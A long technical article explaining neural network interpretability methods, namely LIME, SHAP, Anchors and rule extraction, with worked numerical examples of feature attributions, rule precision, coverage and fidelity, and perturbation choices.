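# Rules and Feature Attributions as Explanations of Neural Network Predictions

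## Explaining one prediction and explaining many

Feature attributions and rules are two ways to explain a neural network's predictions. A feature attribution gives each part of a single input a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. A rule is a statement that if certain conditions hold, the network gives a certain output. Researchers developed both because a trained network doesn't give reasons for its predictions. For example, a program that labels a photograph "beagle" returns the label and a few numbers, but no reason that a person could check against what they know about dogs.

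### From an input to a label

An image classifier is a function that takes an image as a long list of numbers, typically three colour values per pixel, and returns one number for each label in a fixed set. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines the prediction as the label with the largest number. Layers of small units, called neurons, lie between the input and the output. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions mostly match the labels on example images. After that the weights stay fixed, and anyone with the model file can read them all.

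Reading a network's weights does little to explain its predictions. Craven (1996) gives several reasons in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*. The most obvious is the number of weights. Networks at the time had hundreds or thousands, and current ones have far more. The other reasons apply even to a small network. The effect of one input on the output usually depends on the other inputs, so the same bright pixel can favour "dog" in one picture and count against it in another. The neurons in the middle layers also may not match anything people have a word for. A property such as "floppy ears" may be spread over many neurons, each of which may also help represent many other properties.

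An explanation therefore has to be simpler than the network and refer to features that a person recognises. In a table of loan applicants, a feature is a column, such as income; in a text, it is a word. A single pixel is too small to mean anything, so explanations of image classifiers often use superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels that each count as one feature. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced the attribution method LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, stress that the features in an explanation can differ from the ones the network uses. The network receives colour values, while the explanation refers to patches that are present or absent. They admit that this limits what an explanation can show. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches will explain the label, because the tone is in all of them.

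To find out which features matter, LIME and many related methods treat the network as a black box and query it on altered copies of the input. The perturbation distribution determines which copies a method can draw and how probable each one is. In an image, LIME greys out some of the superpixels. Anchors, a rule-finding method introduced in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), keeps some superpixels and covers the rest with another photograph; in a sentence, it replaces words with similar words of the same part of speech. The resulting scores or rules describe the network's behaviour on those copies, which can be strange. In one image that the network still labelled "beagle", the dog was under water. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) count the perturbation distribution among five choices that determine what an attribution means, and they argue that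 every attribution method involves such choices.

### One small network, explained both ways

Craven illustrates rules with a small network that has five yes/no features and a single output neuron. Features 1 to 5 have weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The network adds the weights of the true features to a constant of −9 and predicts "yes" when the total is above zero. If features 1 and 2 are true and the other three are false, the total is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, so the prediction is "yes".

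An attribution for this input requires a baseline. Suppose that each feature is true half the time, independently of the others. The average total is then −4, and this input's total is 1, so the attribution divides a difference of 5 among the features. For an additive total like this one, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives each feature a score equal to its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The scores are +3, +2, −2, 0 and +2. Feature 3 gets a negative score because it is false here and would have raised the total if it were true. Feature 5 gets a positive score because its weight is negative and it is false.

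For a real network the scores come from a formula of the same shape:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ

Here φ₀ is a starting value, each φᵢ is the score of one feature, and zᵢ is 1 if that feature keeps its value from the input and 0 if the method removes it. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME and five other methods fit this form, and SHAP is their method for choosing the scores. The function g is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the network, in this case only near one input. When the input is an image, the scores are usually drawn as a heat map, called an attribution map, over the pixels or superpixels.

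The corresponding rule for the small network is that if features 1 and 2 are true and feature 5 is false, the prediction is "yes". These conditions bring the total to 1, and it cannot fall below that because feature 4 has no effect and feature 3 can only add to it. The conditions are therefore sufficient, meaning that they guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are. All three are needed for this guarantee, since without the condition on feature 5, for instance, the total can fall to −3. The rule applies to four of the 32 possible inputs, including the one scored above. Craven lists two more rules (features 1, 2 and 3 all true; or 1 and 3 true and 5 false), and the three together describe the network exactly. By contrast, rules extracted from a large image classifier are nearly always approximate.

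### Form and scope

The small example mixes two distinctions that discussions of explanation often conflate. An explanation's form can be a list of scores or a rule, and its scope can be a single input or many.

| | One input | Many inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores** | LIME, SHAP | SHAP values averaged over a dataset |
| **Rule** | Anchors (a rule found from one input) | Rule sets extracted from the network |

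Whether an explanation should cover one prediction or many depends on its purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model. In their example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor treating that patient can use this list. A hospital deciding whether to install the model needs to know how it behaves on future patients, and one patient's scores are weak evidence of that. A feature that matters a lot near one input may matter little over the whole range of inputs, and vice versa.

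Feature scores for single predictions can be combined to show which features matter across many inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a review of the methods behind SHAP, lists this global understanding among the uses of such scores. It usually involves averaging the absolute value of each feature's score over a dataset. This is straightforward for a table, where "income" is the same column in every row, but much less so for photographs, because the twelfth superpixel of one picture has no counterpart in the next.

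Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts kept out of training. The LIME scores for one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. Those scores alone could not show whether the classifier relied on these words in other posts. In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". This finding resembles a rule about many inputs, but it describes the labels in the data and would need a separate check against the classifier's own outputs.

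Anchors, the easiest method to misclassify, explains a single prediction with a rule rather than feature attributions. It starts from one input and looks for a set of conditions, all true of that input, under which the prediction stays the same with at least a chosen probability while the rest of the input varies. Ribeiro and colleagues set that probability at 0.95. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", which their network rates as positive, the anchor consists of the words "not" and "bad". The rule is about the two words together and gives neither a score. The method is local because the conditions come from this one sentence and the 95% refers to altered versions of it.

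An anchor for an image shows patches that are together enough to keep the label, but not how much each one contributed. Its resemblance to an attribution map with only two shades may be the source of the confusion. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, listing LIME and SHAP among the attribution methods and describing Anchors separately as a source of local decision rules.

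An anchor for an image also cannot be applied directly to other images. A reader can check whether a new sentence contains "not" and "bad", but a new photograph does not contain the same superpixels as the original. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that their image explanations cannot be used for comparisons across images. A rule meant to cover many images needs conditions that have the same meaning in all of them, such as a threshold on a particular neuron's activation.

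The history helps explain why form and scope became linked. Work on extracting rules from networks goes back at least to a method that Saito and Nakano published in 1988. By December 1995 there was enough of it for a review, *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). Most of that work aimed to describe the whole network, so "rule" came to suggest "global". LIME in 2016 and SHAP in 2017 explained single predictions with scores, so "local" came to suggest a heat map. The three people who created LIME published Anchors in 2018. The meaning of "local" has also changed. In Craven's thesis, a "local" method extracts rules neuron by neuron and then chains them together, which in today's terms still gives an explanation for many inputs. CFIRE, which works only on tables, builds global rules from attributions for many single inputs.

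### Precision, coverage, recall and fidelity

Four measures recur in evaluations of rules, and an invented example is enough to define them. Given 1,000 images, a network labels 400 of them "dog". A proposed rule has the conclusion "the network predicts dog". Its conditions hold for 200 of the images, and the network labels 196 of those "dog".

| | Network predicts "dog" | Network predicts another label | Total |
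|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule's conditions hold** | 196 | 4 | 200 |
| **They do not hold** | 204 | 596 | 800 |
| **Total** | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule for which its conclusion is true, here 196 out of 200 (98%). Coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule, here 200 out of 1,000 (20%). Recall is the share that satisfy the rule among inputs for which the conclusion is true, here 196 out of 400 (49%). Recall equals precision times coverage divided by the share of images that the network classifies as "dog" (0.98 × 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.49).

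A rule can have high precision without fully explaining the network. This rule is almost never wrong where it applies, but it leaves more than half of the "dog" predictions unexplained. At the other extreme, a rule with no conditions ("the network always predicts dog") has 100% coverage and 100% recall, but 40% precision. Adding a condition can never increase coverage. People usually add one to increase precision, though an increase isn't guaranteed.

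Fidelity is how often an explanation, used as a predictor, agrees with the network. Predicting "dog" where the rule applies and "not dog" everywhere else agrees with the network on 196 + 596 = 792 images, so fidelity is 79.2%. Predicting "not dog" for every image would score 60%. Of the 208 disagreements, 204 are images that the network classifies as "dog" but the rule does not cover. If one instead makes no prediction where the rule does not apply, agreement on the remaining images equals the rule's precision, 98%. A published fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which convention was used.

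Of the four, fidelity carries over most directly to scores. A LIME surrogate makes predictions near its input, and one can check them against the network's. A bare list of scores has no conditions, so one cannot compute its coverage.

None of these measures depends on whether the network is right. If 30 of the 196 images actually show wolves, the rule's precision is still 98%, because the rule describes what the network predicts. Müller and colleagues make the same point about the rules that CFIRE produces. Agreement and correctness can differ considerably, as Craven and Shavlik's results in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* show. Their method, TREPAN, builds a decision tree as a surrogate for a whole network. On heart-disease data, the tree agreed with its network on 94.1% of test cases, while the network was correct on 84.5% and the tree on 81.8%. On data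 about promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), the tree was correct on 87.6% of test cases but agreed with the network on only 85.7%. That tree classified the data well enough, but its agreement with the network was the lowest of the four trees they tested, which made it the weakest explanation.

Both percentages are called precision, but they also cannot be ranked against each other because they are measured over different inputs. The 98% above is a share of the 200 separate images that satisfy the rule, while the 95% target in Anchors is a share of altered copies of one input.

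## How LIME and SHAP score the parts of one input

LIME and SHAP both fit a weighted sum to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input. They can still score the same prediction differently, mainly because they weight the copies differently. The scores also depend on what counts as a part and what replaces a hidden part, and neither method specifies these choices.

### LIME on an image

LIME first cuts the image into superpixels. Its default algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels that are close in colour and position. A common alternative, SLIC, clusters pixels using three numbers for colour and two for position. *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2022) points out that the user has to choose the number of superpixels in advance.

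LIME then makes the altered copies, 1,000 by default, and removes each superpixel from each copy with probability one half, according to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021). The original paper greyed out the removed superpixels, but the default code fills each one with its own average colour unless the user picks another. LIME records each copy as a list, with a one for each superpixel kept and a zero for each removed, and gets the network's probability for one label on that copy.

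Each label needs its own explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a network's top three labels for a photograph: "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). The guitar was acoustic, and the superpixels that supported "electric guitar" suggested that the network chose that label because of the fretboard.

The last step is to fit a surrogate to the 1,000 outputs. In general form, LIME looks for the surrogate that minimises

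L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the network, g is the surrogate and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. L measures how badly g imitates f near the input x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is its list of ones and zeros, and D is its distance from the original. The weight πₓ(z) is 1 for the original and falls as D grows, at a rate set by the kernel width σ. Since g is a weighted sum, its coefficients are the scores.

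To keep the explanation short, the original paper allows at most K non-zero scores. Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, selects the K features, which are then refitted by ordinary least squares. The default image code scores every superpixel and typically highlights the five with the highest positive scores. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) notes that LIME does not specify how many to show. A heat map avoids that choice and can show the superpixels that count against the label.

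### What each setting does

Segmentation determines what can receive a score. Garreau and Mardaoui test this with a toy detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel scores about 1. If the shape spans four, each scores about 1/8, even though the detector needs all four.

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured the effect on scanned pages. They trained a network to sort documents into 16 types and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. LIME's surrogate accounted for 39% of the variation in the network's output with quickshift superpixels and 22% with SLIC. When they instead used character-recognition software to draw boxes around pieces of text and treated each box as a feature, the figure rose to 56%.

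The boxes also showed that networks learn to rely on a shortcut, the identification codes that reveal the type of many of these documents. In a sample of 60 pages, the text-box version ranked a code as the most important region on 15. SLIC put the code in its top five on only 5 of those 15, and the code's average rank on the other ten was about 39. This is probably because SLIC merges a small code with the background around it. However, the comparison covers only the pages where the text boxes found a code, so it can't show whether SLIC ever found one that the boxes missed.

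**Fill-in** determines what the network receives in place of a hidden patch. If the replacement colour is close to the original patch, hiding the patch barely changes the image, so an important patch can score near zero. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a band-aid. None of eight simple fills, including black, the image's average colour and colours from neighbouring patches, made the band-aid the top-scoring patch. It came first with LaMa, a network that paints plausible content into gaps.

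The improvement was modest over 100 photographs. Lindl and colleagues cropped each image to the highlighted area and checked how well the network still recognised it, using a measure on which lower is better. The average score went from −1.63 to −1.82, while scores for the middle half of the images spanned more than one point. Each explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4. In one photograph, LaMa restored three rose hips that it should have removed, because slivers of them remained at the edge of the gap. Widening the gap solved the problem.

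**Kernel width** determines how local the explanation is. For images, a copy's default weight depends only on the share of its superpixels that are missing. With 100 superpixels and the default width of 0.25, about 96% of the copies have between 40 and 60 missing, and their weights fall from 0.67 at 40 to 0.34 at 60. The photograph's "neighbourhood" therefore consists mostly of copies with about half their superpixels missing. The original paper describes a different scheme, which first picks at random how many superpixels to keep and so produces more copies that are nearly intact.

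With a very wide kernel, all copies count equally, and a superpixel's score becomes the average output when it is visible minus the average when it is hidden. With a very narrow kernel, only nearly intact copies count, and the default sampling produces almost none. For tables, the default width is ¾√m, where m is the number of features. *Green LIME* (2025) suggests that this value simply worked best in the developers' experiments. A small width suits a network whose output changes sharply, but a user who doesn't know the shape of the function has no good way to choose the width. *Regional Explanations* (2026) similarly criticizes LIME's definition for relying on arbitrary heuristics.

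If the **sample count**, the number of copies, is too small, the scores vary from run to run. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the scores converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows, but their guarantee requires too many copies to be useful in practice. The required number grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with a factor that is about 10²⁷ at the default width. In their experiments with simple detectors, 1,000 copies gave scores close to the predicted ones.

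Many variants of LIME change one of these steps, and the review *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) groups them by the step they change. US-LIME, for instance, concentrates its samples near the boundary between labels, and Sig-LIME replaces the weighted sum with a random forest (a large set of decision trees), which can represent features that act together.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

SHAP takes its scores from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The features are the players, and v(S) is the network's output when only the features in the set S are present. With M features, the score of feature i is

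φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty one. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an equivalent description that is easier to picture. Add the features one at a time in a random order, note how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and average that change over all possible orders.

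The argument for this formula is that no other formula meets the following requirements:

- The scores add up to the difference between the output with all features present and the output with none.
- A feature that never changes the output scores zero.
- Two features that have the same effect in every combination get the same score.
- If a model is the sum of two models, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the two.

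Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different list of requirements. Their list includes consistency, which means that a feature's score can't go down if the network changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They conclude that LIME with its usual settings must violate consistency or the requirement that the scores add up. But the proof takes v as given. Sundararajan and Najmi object that researchers define v in several ways with very different results, so proving that the formula is unique doesn't make the explanation unique.

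Computing Shapley values exactly requires the network's output for all 2ᴹ sets of features, which for 100 superpixels is about 10³⁰ queries. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation for any model, turns the problem into a regression like LIME's. It drops the complexity penalty and gives a copy with k features present the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the fit to match the network exactly on the empty and the complete input. With ten features, a copy with one feature present or one feature missing has a weight of 0.1, while a copy with five present has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME's weights, by contrast, are high only near the complete input. With many features KernelSHAP still can't query every set, so it estimates the regression from a sample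 of them.

### Two superpixels

An invented example with two superpixels, A and B, shows how the weights affect the fit. The third column lists weights like those LIME uses, and the last column lists the values of the weighted sum that fits best under those weights.

| Visible | "Dog" probability | Weight | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A and B** | 0.9 | 1 | 0.887 |
| **A only** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.527 |
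| **B only** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.327 |
| **Neither** | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.033 |

Patch A raises the probability by 0.4 when patch B is hidden and by 0.6 when B is visible. B raises it by 0.2 when A is hidden and by 0.4 when A is visible. Together, the two patches therefore raise it by 0.2 more than the sum of their separate effects, and any method that gives one score per patch has to allocate that 0.2 somehow.

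The Shapley value averages over the two possible orders. A scores (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5 and B scores (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3. Together with the starting value of 0.1, they add up to 0.9.

The weighted fit gives A a score of 0.56 and B a score of 0.36. Copies in which B is visible have weights of 1 and 0.5, and copies in which B is hidden have weights of 0.5 and 0.1. A's effect when B is visible therefore counts four times as much as its effect when B is hidden (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56). The fit predicts a negative probability for the empty image, but this error has little influence on the fit because the empty image has a weight of only 0.1.

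Applied to the same four outputs, KernelSHAP has to match the values for the empty and complete images, 0.1 and 0.9, exactly. It gives the other two copies equal weight and returns scores of 0.5 and 0.3. LIME's default width would instead give the empty image a weight of only about 0.0003. Ignoring the small penalty on large coefficients in the default code, its scores would be close to 0.6 and 0.4, which are the drops in probability from hiding each patch in the complete image. Both pairs of scores are valid because Shapley values divide up the whole change from an empty image to a complete one, while LIME approximates what happens near the complete one.

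The difference can even reverse the sign of an attribution. Lundberg and Lee use a made-up sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of (5 − 3)/2 = +1. A fit with the weights from the table gives each one −1.4, because removing either symptom from this patient raises the score from 2 to 5. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit and found that their answers agreed with SHAP much more than with the other methods. The +1 would still mislead someone who wants to know what would happen if the cough went away.

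On photographs, the formula seems to matter less than these examples suggest. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) compared formulas on identical sets of altered copies, using 1,000 photographs, three networks and about 49 patches per image. They tested the LIME and SHAP regressions and two simple averages, one of which is the mean output when a patch is visible. They scored each map by the difference between the average probability when the least important pixels were covered first and the average when the most important were covered first.

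With 400 random copies, all four formulas scored between 22.3% and 24.1%. With 50 copies, the regressions scored 6.8% and the averages 16.0%, probably because each regression had to fit 50 unknowns (49 scores and a constant) to only 50 copies. With 400 copies, how the copies were chosen made a larger difference than the formula. When Pihlgren and Främling used copies that were mostly intact or mostly covered, as KernelSHAP does by default, SHAP's result fell from 22.3% to 17.3%. Their version of LIME had no closeness weights, so the experiment doesn't test kernel width.

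### What a missing feature means

The Shapley formula uses the network's output when some features are missing, but most networks require a value for every feature. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) argues that the three common ways to fill in the missing values are not interchangeable.

The simplest way to remove a feature is to replace its value with a fixed baseline, such as zero or the average. This takes only one query per set of features, but a neutral value rarely exists. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* illustrates this with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With a baseline of zero, a man's gender scores 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1, although the model's predictions are the same. An average baseline removes this discrepancy, but it compares the man with a person whose gender is coded halfway between male and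 female, a value that never occurs in the data.

A marginal fill-in takes the missing values from other rows of the data and averages the model's outputs. It ignores how the missing features relate to the present ones, so it can combine a height of two metres with a weight of 40 kilograms. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) also lists a cruder version, which draws each missing value uniformly from the feature's whole range, so rare values are as likely to be drawn as common ones.

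A conditional fill-in uses only values that are plausible given the features that are present. This avoids impossible combinations, but it can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a case in which the model outputs y² and ignores x. In nearly all of the data, x is 1 and y is either 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. The input to explain is a rare one, with x = 5, y = 5 and an output of 25. Since x is 5 only when y is 5, knowing x is as informative as knowing y, and each feature gets half of the 22.5 difference between this output and the average. In a linear model of diabetes that used three of ten measurements, the conditional version also gave non-zero scores to the seven unused ones, while a fixed baseline gave them zero.

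The better fill-in depends on the purpose of the explanation. A fixed baseline or a marginal fill-in is better for finding out which inputs the program uses, for example to check that a loan model doesn't use gender. A conditional fill-in is better for finding out which information in the input predicts the output. When features are independent, the marginal and conditional versions are the same. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional version but then assume independence to make the calculation practical, so published "SHAP values" often don't match the definition.

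For images, painting in plausible content is close to a conditional fill-in because the new content depends on what is still visible, which is why the rose hips came back. A different fill-in could also reverse the ranking in the two-superpixel example. If another way of hiding A left the probability at 0.7 instead of 0.3 when B is visible, and the other three outputs stayed the same, A's Shapley value would fall to 0.3 and B's would rise to 0.5.

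The same choices arise with language models. The features can be words, sentences or passages of a prompt, and the output has to be a single number, such as the probability of a particular reply. Deleting a word may leave the prompt ungrammatical, while replacing it introduces a new meaning. Scoring whole sentences takes fewer queries but can't show which word in a sentence mattered.

### Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM

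The other common attribution maps for images are gradient saliency and Grad-CAM, and both need access to the inside of the network. Gradient saliency calculates how quickly a label's score changes when each pixel changes slightly, and shows faster changes as brighter pixels. It needs no patches, fill-in or sampling, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing pixels. Once a network gives "dog" a probability near 1, small changes to the pixels that led to that output may hardly affect it. Integrated gradients addresses this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one, so it again requires choosing a baseline. Garreau and Mardaoui found that, for networks whose output changes smoothly, LIME's scores resemble these totals added up over each superpixel. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, made up of many coarse grids that each record where one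 learned pattern appears in the image. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the label's score with respect to that grid, adds the grids together, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the image's size. A Grad-CAM map therefore shows broad regions and omits evidence against the label.

### Averaging SHAP values over many inputs

To summarize a whole model, researchers average the absolute SHAP values, because positive and negative scores tend to cancel out. In a linear model with independent features, the signed scores average exactly zero over the data.

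Taking absolute values removes the direction of the effect. In Craven's five-feature network, feature 2 has a weight of 4 and feature 5 has a weight of −4. If each is true half the time, both score +2 or −2 on every input, so both have a mean absolute score of 2. They rank as equally important, even though feature 2 raises the total when it is true and feature 5 lowers it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* also uses the individual scores, which keep their signs, to show non-linear effects and interactions in a model that predicts income from census data.

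Averaging also hides how a feature's importance varies across inputs. A feature that adds 0.5 to the output on 1% of inputs and nothing on the rest has the same average as one that adds 0.005 on every input. The first could be a shortcut that decides the output for a small group of inputs, but a chart of averages would put it near the bottom.

Ribeiro and colleagues propose SP-LIME, a summary method that keeps the individual explanations. It adds up the absolute scores of each feature over many inputs and takes the square root as that feature's importance. It then picks a small set of inputs whose explanations together cover as much of the total importance as possible, so that a person with limited time doesn't keep seeing the same words. This works for text. For images, they suggest matching superpixels by properties such as colour histograms, but leave that to future work.

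## How Anchors finds a rule around one input

An attribution doesn't show which other inputs it applies to. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the problem with two short film reviews. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight because it helps make the network's rating positive. A reader who applied that weight to a review containing "not good" would expect "not" to help there too, but it doesn't. The anchor {not, bad} avoids this mistake because it applies only to sentences that contain both words. If either word is missing, the rule gives no information about the prediction.

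### The definition

Let x be the input, f the network and D the perturbation distribution around x. A rule A is a set of conditions, and D(z|A) is the distribution of altered copies z that satisfy all of them. The rule is an anchor if x satisfies it and

prec(A) = E[ 1(f(z) = f(x)) ] ≥ τ, with z drawn from D(z|A)

The term in brackets is 1 if a copy gets the same label as x and 0 otherwise, so prec(A) is the share of these copies that keep the label. The threshold τ is the smallest share allowed.

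Nobody can calculate this share exactly for an arbitrary network. Anchors therefore estimates it from samples and requires only that the estimate be reliable enough:

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Many rules can meet this requirement. A rule that fixes every feature of x always does, but it is useless because it applies to no other input. Anchors therefore searches for the qualifying rule with the greatest coverage, which Ribeiro and colleagues define as the probability that a copy drawn from D satisfies the rule.

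Coverage here is the share of altered copies that satisfy the rule, which may differ from the share of all inputs that do. For a table, D consists of rows from a dataset, so the two shares are the same if the dataset is representative. For a sentence, D consists of variations on that sentence, and the share of them that contain "not" and "bad" is a poor estimate of the share of real reviews that do.

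An anchor also guarantees less than the rule for Craven's five-feature network, which held whatever values the other features took. With τ at 0.95, an anchor allows exceptions on up to 5% of the copies, and it covers only the kinds of change that D can produce.

### The search

A sentence of 20 different words has about a million possible rules, and estimating the precision of each one takes many queries to the network. Anchors avoids most of this work by building rules one condition at a time. It starts with the empty rule, which every copy satisfies, and makes one candidate for each condition it could add. It then estimates which candidate has the highest precision, keeps that one, and repeats until the rule qualifies.

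Testing every candidate on the same number of copies would waste queries on clearly bad ones. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each candidate is a machine, and each pull draws one altered copy that satisfies the candidate and checks whether the label stays the same. The aim is to find the best candidate with as few pulls as possible.

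Anchors decides which machine to pull using KL-LUCB, a method from *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan, 2013). KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval for the precision of every candidate. At each step it draws one copy for the candidate with the highest estimated precision and one for the other candidate with the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound is no more than ε above the first's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's.

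A search that keeps only one rule at a time cannot remove a word once it has added it. In "This movie is not bad", the word "not" alone may be a poor candidate, because it reverses the meaning of whatever follows it. If a less useful word such as "movie" scored highest in the first round, the search might end with {movie, not, bad}. Anchors therefore uses a beam search, which keeps the B best rules in each round and extends all of them.

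The beam search keeps the anchor with the highest coverage it has found so far. It discards any candidate whose coverage is no higher than that anchor's, since adding conditions can never increase coverage. When no candidates remain, it returns the best anchor it has found. A better one may exist, because the beam can drop a rule that would have led to it.

The defaults in the 2018 paper are τ = 0.95, B = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Ribeiro and colleagues call these values reasonable and leave the study of their effect on the results to future work. Generating an explanation took them between a few seconds and a few minutes.

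*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes an earlier version of the method, called aLIME, which looked for the shortest rule with high precision and kept only one rule at a time. It compared candidates using Hoeffding bounds, whose width depends on the number of samples but not on the observed precision. KL-LUCB's intervals are narrower when the precision is close to 1, as it must be for an anchor.

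### One search step with invented counts

Suppose the search has kept the rule {not} and is choosing a second word. Suppose also that it draws copies in batches of 20 instead of one at a time, which keeps the example short. The counts are invented.

If n copies of a candidate give an observed precision p, its interval contains every value q for which

n · [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] ≤ 3

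The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in the method's name, which measures how poorly q fits an observed share of p. The 3 is about ln(1/0.05). The real algorithm uses a larger number, which makes its intervals wider, because its guarantee has to hold for all candidates and all steps at once.

| Candidate | Same label in first 20 copies | Bound on precision | Same label after second batch | Bound on precision |
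|---|---|---|---|---|
| **{not, bad}** | 19 | at least 0.74 | 39 of 40 | at least 0.86 |
| **{not, movie}** | 13 | at most 0.87 | 25 of 40 | at most 0.79 |
| **{not, is}** | 12 | at most 0.83 | no new copies | at most 0.83 |
| **{not, this}** | 11 | at most 0.79 | no new copies | at most 0.79 |

After the first batch, {not, bad} has the highest estimate, and {not, movie} has the highest upper bound among the other candidates. That upper bound, 0.87, exceeds the lower bound of {not, bad}, 0.74, by more than the tolerance of 0.1, so these two candidates get another 20 copies each. The lower bound of {not, bad} then rises to 0.86, above every other candidate's upper bound, so the search selects it. The two weakest candidates needed only 20 copies each.

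The winner is not yet an anchor, because its lower bound of 0.86 is below τ = 0.95. Its upper bound is above τ, so the search keeps drawing copies for this rule alone until the whole interval lies on one side of τ. If 98% of the copies keep the label, this takes about 250 copies, compared with about 1,700 for a Hoeffding bound at the same confidence. If only 96% keep the label, even the KL interval needs nearly 2,700, because 0.96 is close to the threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a similar problem when two candidates have almost equal precision, and suggest a higher tolerance or a limit on the number of samples.

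### How the copies differ for text, tables and images

For **text**, the 2018 paper's method swaps the free words (those outside the anchor) for similar ones, which keeps the copies coherent. The official release doesn't include this method. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) found in *A Sea of Words* that, by default, the released code replaces each free word, with probability one half, with a placeholder for an unknown word, although users can choose to have the language model BERT fill in the words instead. Many published anchors for text may therefore describe how a network treats sentences full of placeholders.

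The search can also explain one part of a more complicated output. Ribeiro and colleagues asked why a translation system rendered "This" as the feminine "Esta" in the Portuguese version of "This is the question we must address". The anchor was {This, is, question}, which makes sense because the Portuguese word for "question" is feminine. In another test, a system that answers questions about images replied "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?" The anchor was "What". The system gave the same answer to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?", so the rest of the question probably had little effect.

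For **tables**, Anchors takes another row from a validation dataset and overwrites the features named in the rule with the values that the rule requires. The other features keep that row's values, which preserves their relationships to each other but can break their relationships to the fixed features. For example, fixing "relationship = husband" can produce a husband whose sex is female. SHAP often uses the same marginal fill-in to compute its scores.

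The conditions for numerical columns are ranges. For example, a credit score of at most 649 was enough for one lending model to predict a bad loan. Another model predicted whether people released from prison would be arrested again. One of its anchors was "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property", and Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

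For **images**, the picture pasted over the free superpixels can hide much of the object. In the 2016 paper, an anchor for a photograph of a zebra left out the animal's head and some of its legs, and the network still predicted "zebra" for about 95% of the collages. The paper argues that pasting in pictures gives more robust explanations than hiding patches behind grey, though it doesn't report a test of this. A pasted picture is more likely than a grey patch to change the prediction, because it may contain evidence for a different label.

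However, the collages look nothing like real photographs, so a network's behaviour on them may not carry over to ordinary images. This also causes the problem with comparing anchors across images. Ribeiro and colleagues describe finding better perturbation distributions as an open problem.

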